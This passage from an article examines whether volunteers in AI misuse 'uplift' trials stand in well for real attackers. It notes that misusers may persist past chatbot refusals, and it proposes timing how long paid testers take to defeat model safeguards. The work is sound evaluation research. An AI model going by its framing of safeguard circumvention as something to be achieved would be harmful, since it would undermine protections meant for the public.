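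Leaving the safeguards on creates another problem, because volunteers may move on after a refusal that a misuser might spend a whole weekend trying to get around. In OpenAI's trial, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. If volunteers give up sooner than misusers would, success would fall more in the chatbot group than in the other, and even the ratio of the two groups' success rates would be too small. Researchers could instead test separately what people achieve with an unrestricted model and how long skilled, well-paid people take to defeat the safeguards.

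### Could anyone validate the volunteers?

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers and interviewed 16 who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of them on misuse. Shen Zhou Hong, who worked on the laboratory trial, and Ella Guest, who worked on the RAND study, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the field's criticism of itself. The paper concludes that researchers often can't recruit the people they most want to study, and that the substitutes' motivations, incentives and constraints "differ systematically" from those of real adversaries.

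A trial with the wrong success rates could still have relative validity, meaning that it correctly shows that one chatbot helps more than another. So one interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, put it too strongly in saying that if the tasks aren't realistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" But researchers need evidence that the comparison holds outside the trial, and realistic tasks alone don't provide it.

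Another interviewee suggested asking domain experts before a trial how well its tasks represent the real ones, and recording what they think each possible result would imply. This would stop people from dismissing a proxy only after it produces an unwelcome result, though it wouldn't show that the experts were right.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more demanding validation for proxy tasks, which researchers could also apply to people. Nee and colleagues did something similar when they compared burglars with other prisoners and non-offenders. Researchers could recruit people convicted of fraud or hacking, match them with volunteers of similar skill, and give everyone the same harmless exercise, with a chatbot for half of each group. They could then calculate whether the chatbot helped the offenders more than it helped the volunteers.

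AI companies may already have another source of evidence. Anthropic says it gathers intelligence on how people use its systems for fraud, malware and influence operations. An independent team with suitable privacy protections could compare those conversations with volunteers' chat logs, for example by counting how many messages people send after a refusal or a wrong answer. If real misusers continued much longer, researchers would know roughly how much the volunteers' logs understate persistence.

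Both comparisons would overrepresent offenders who got caught, as prison studies of burglary do. Fraudsters also want money, which gives them more in common with paid volunteers than with people who want to kill strangers. If volunteers turned out to be poor substitutes even for fraudsters, it would be hard to defend using them as substitutes for terrorists. Finding that they were good substitutes would strengthen the case for using them in misuse trials, but that case would still rest on the untested assumption that results for one kind of crime apply to another.
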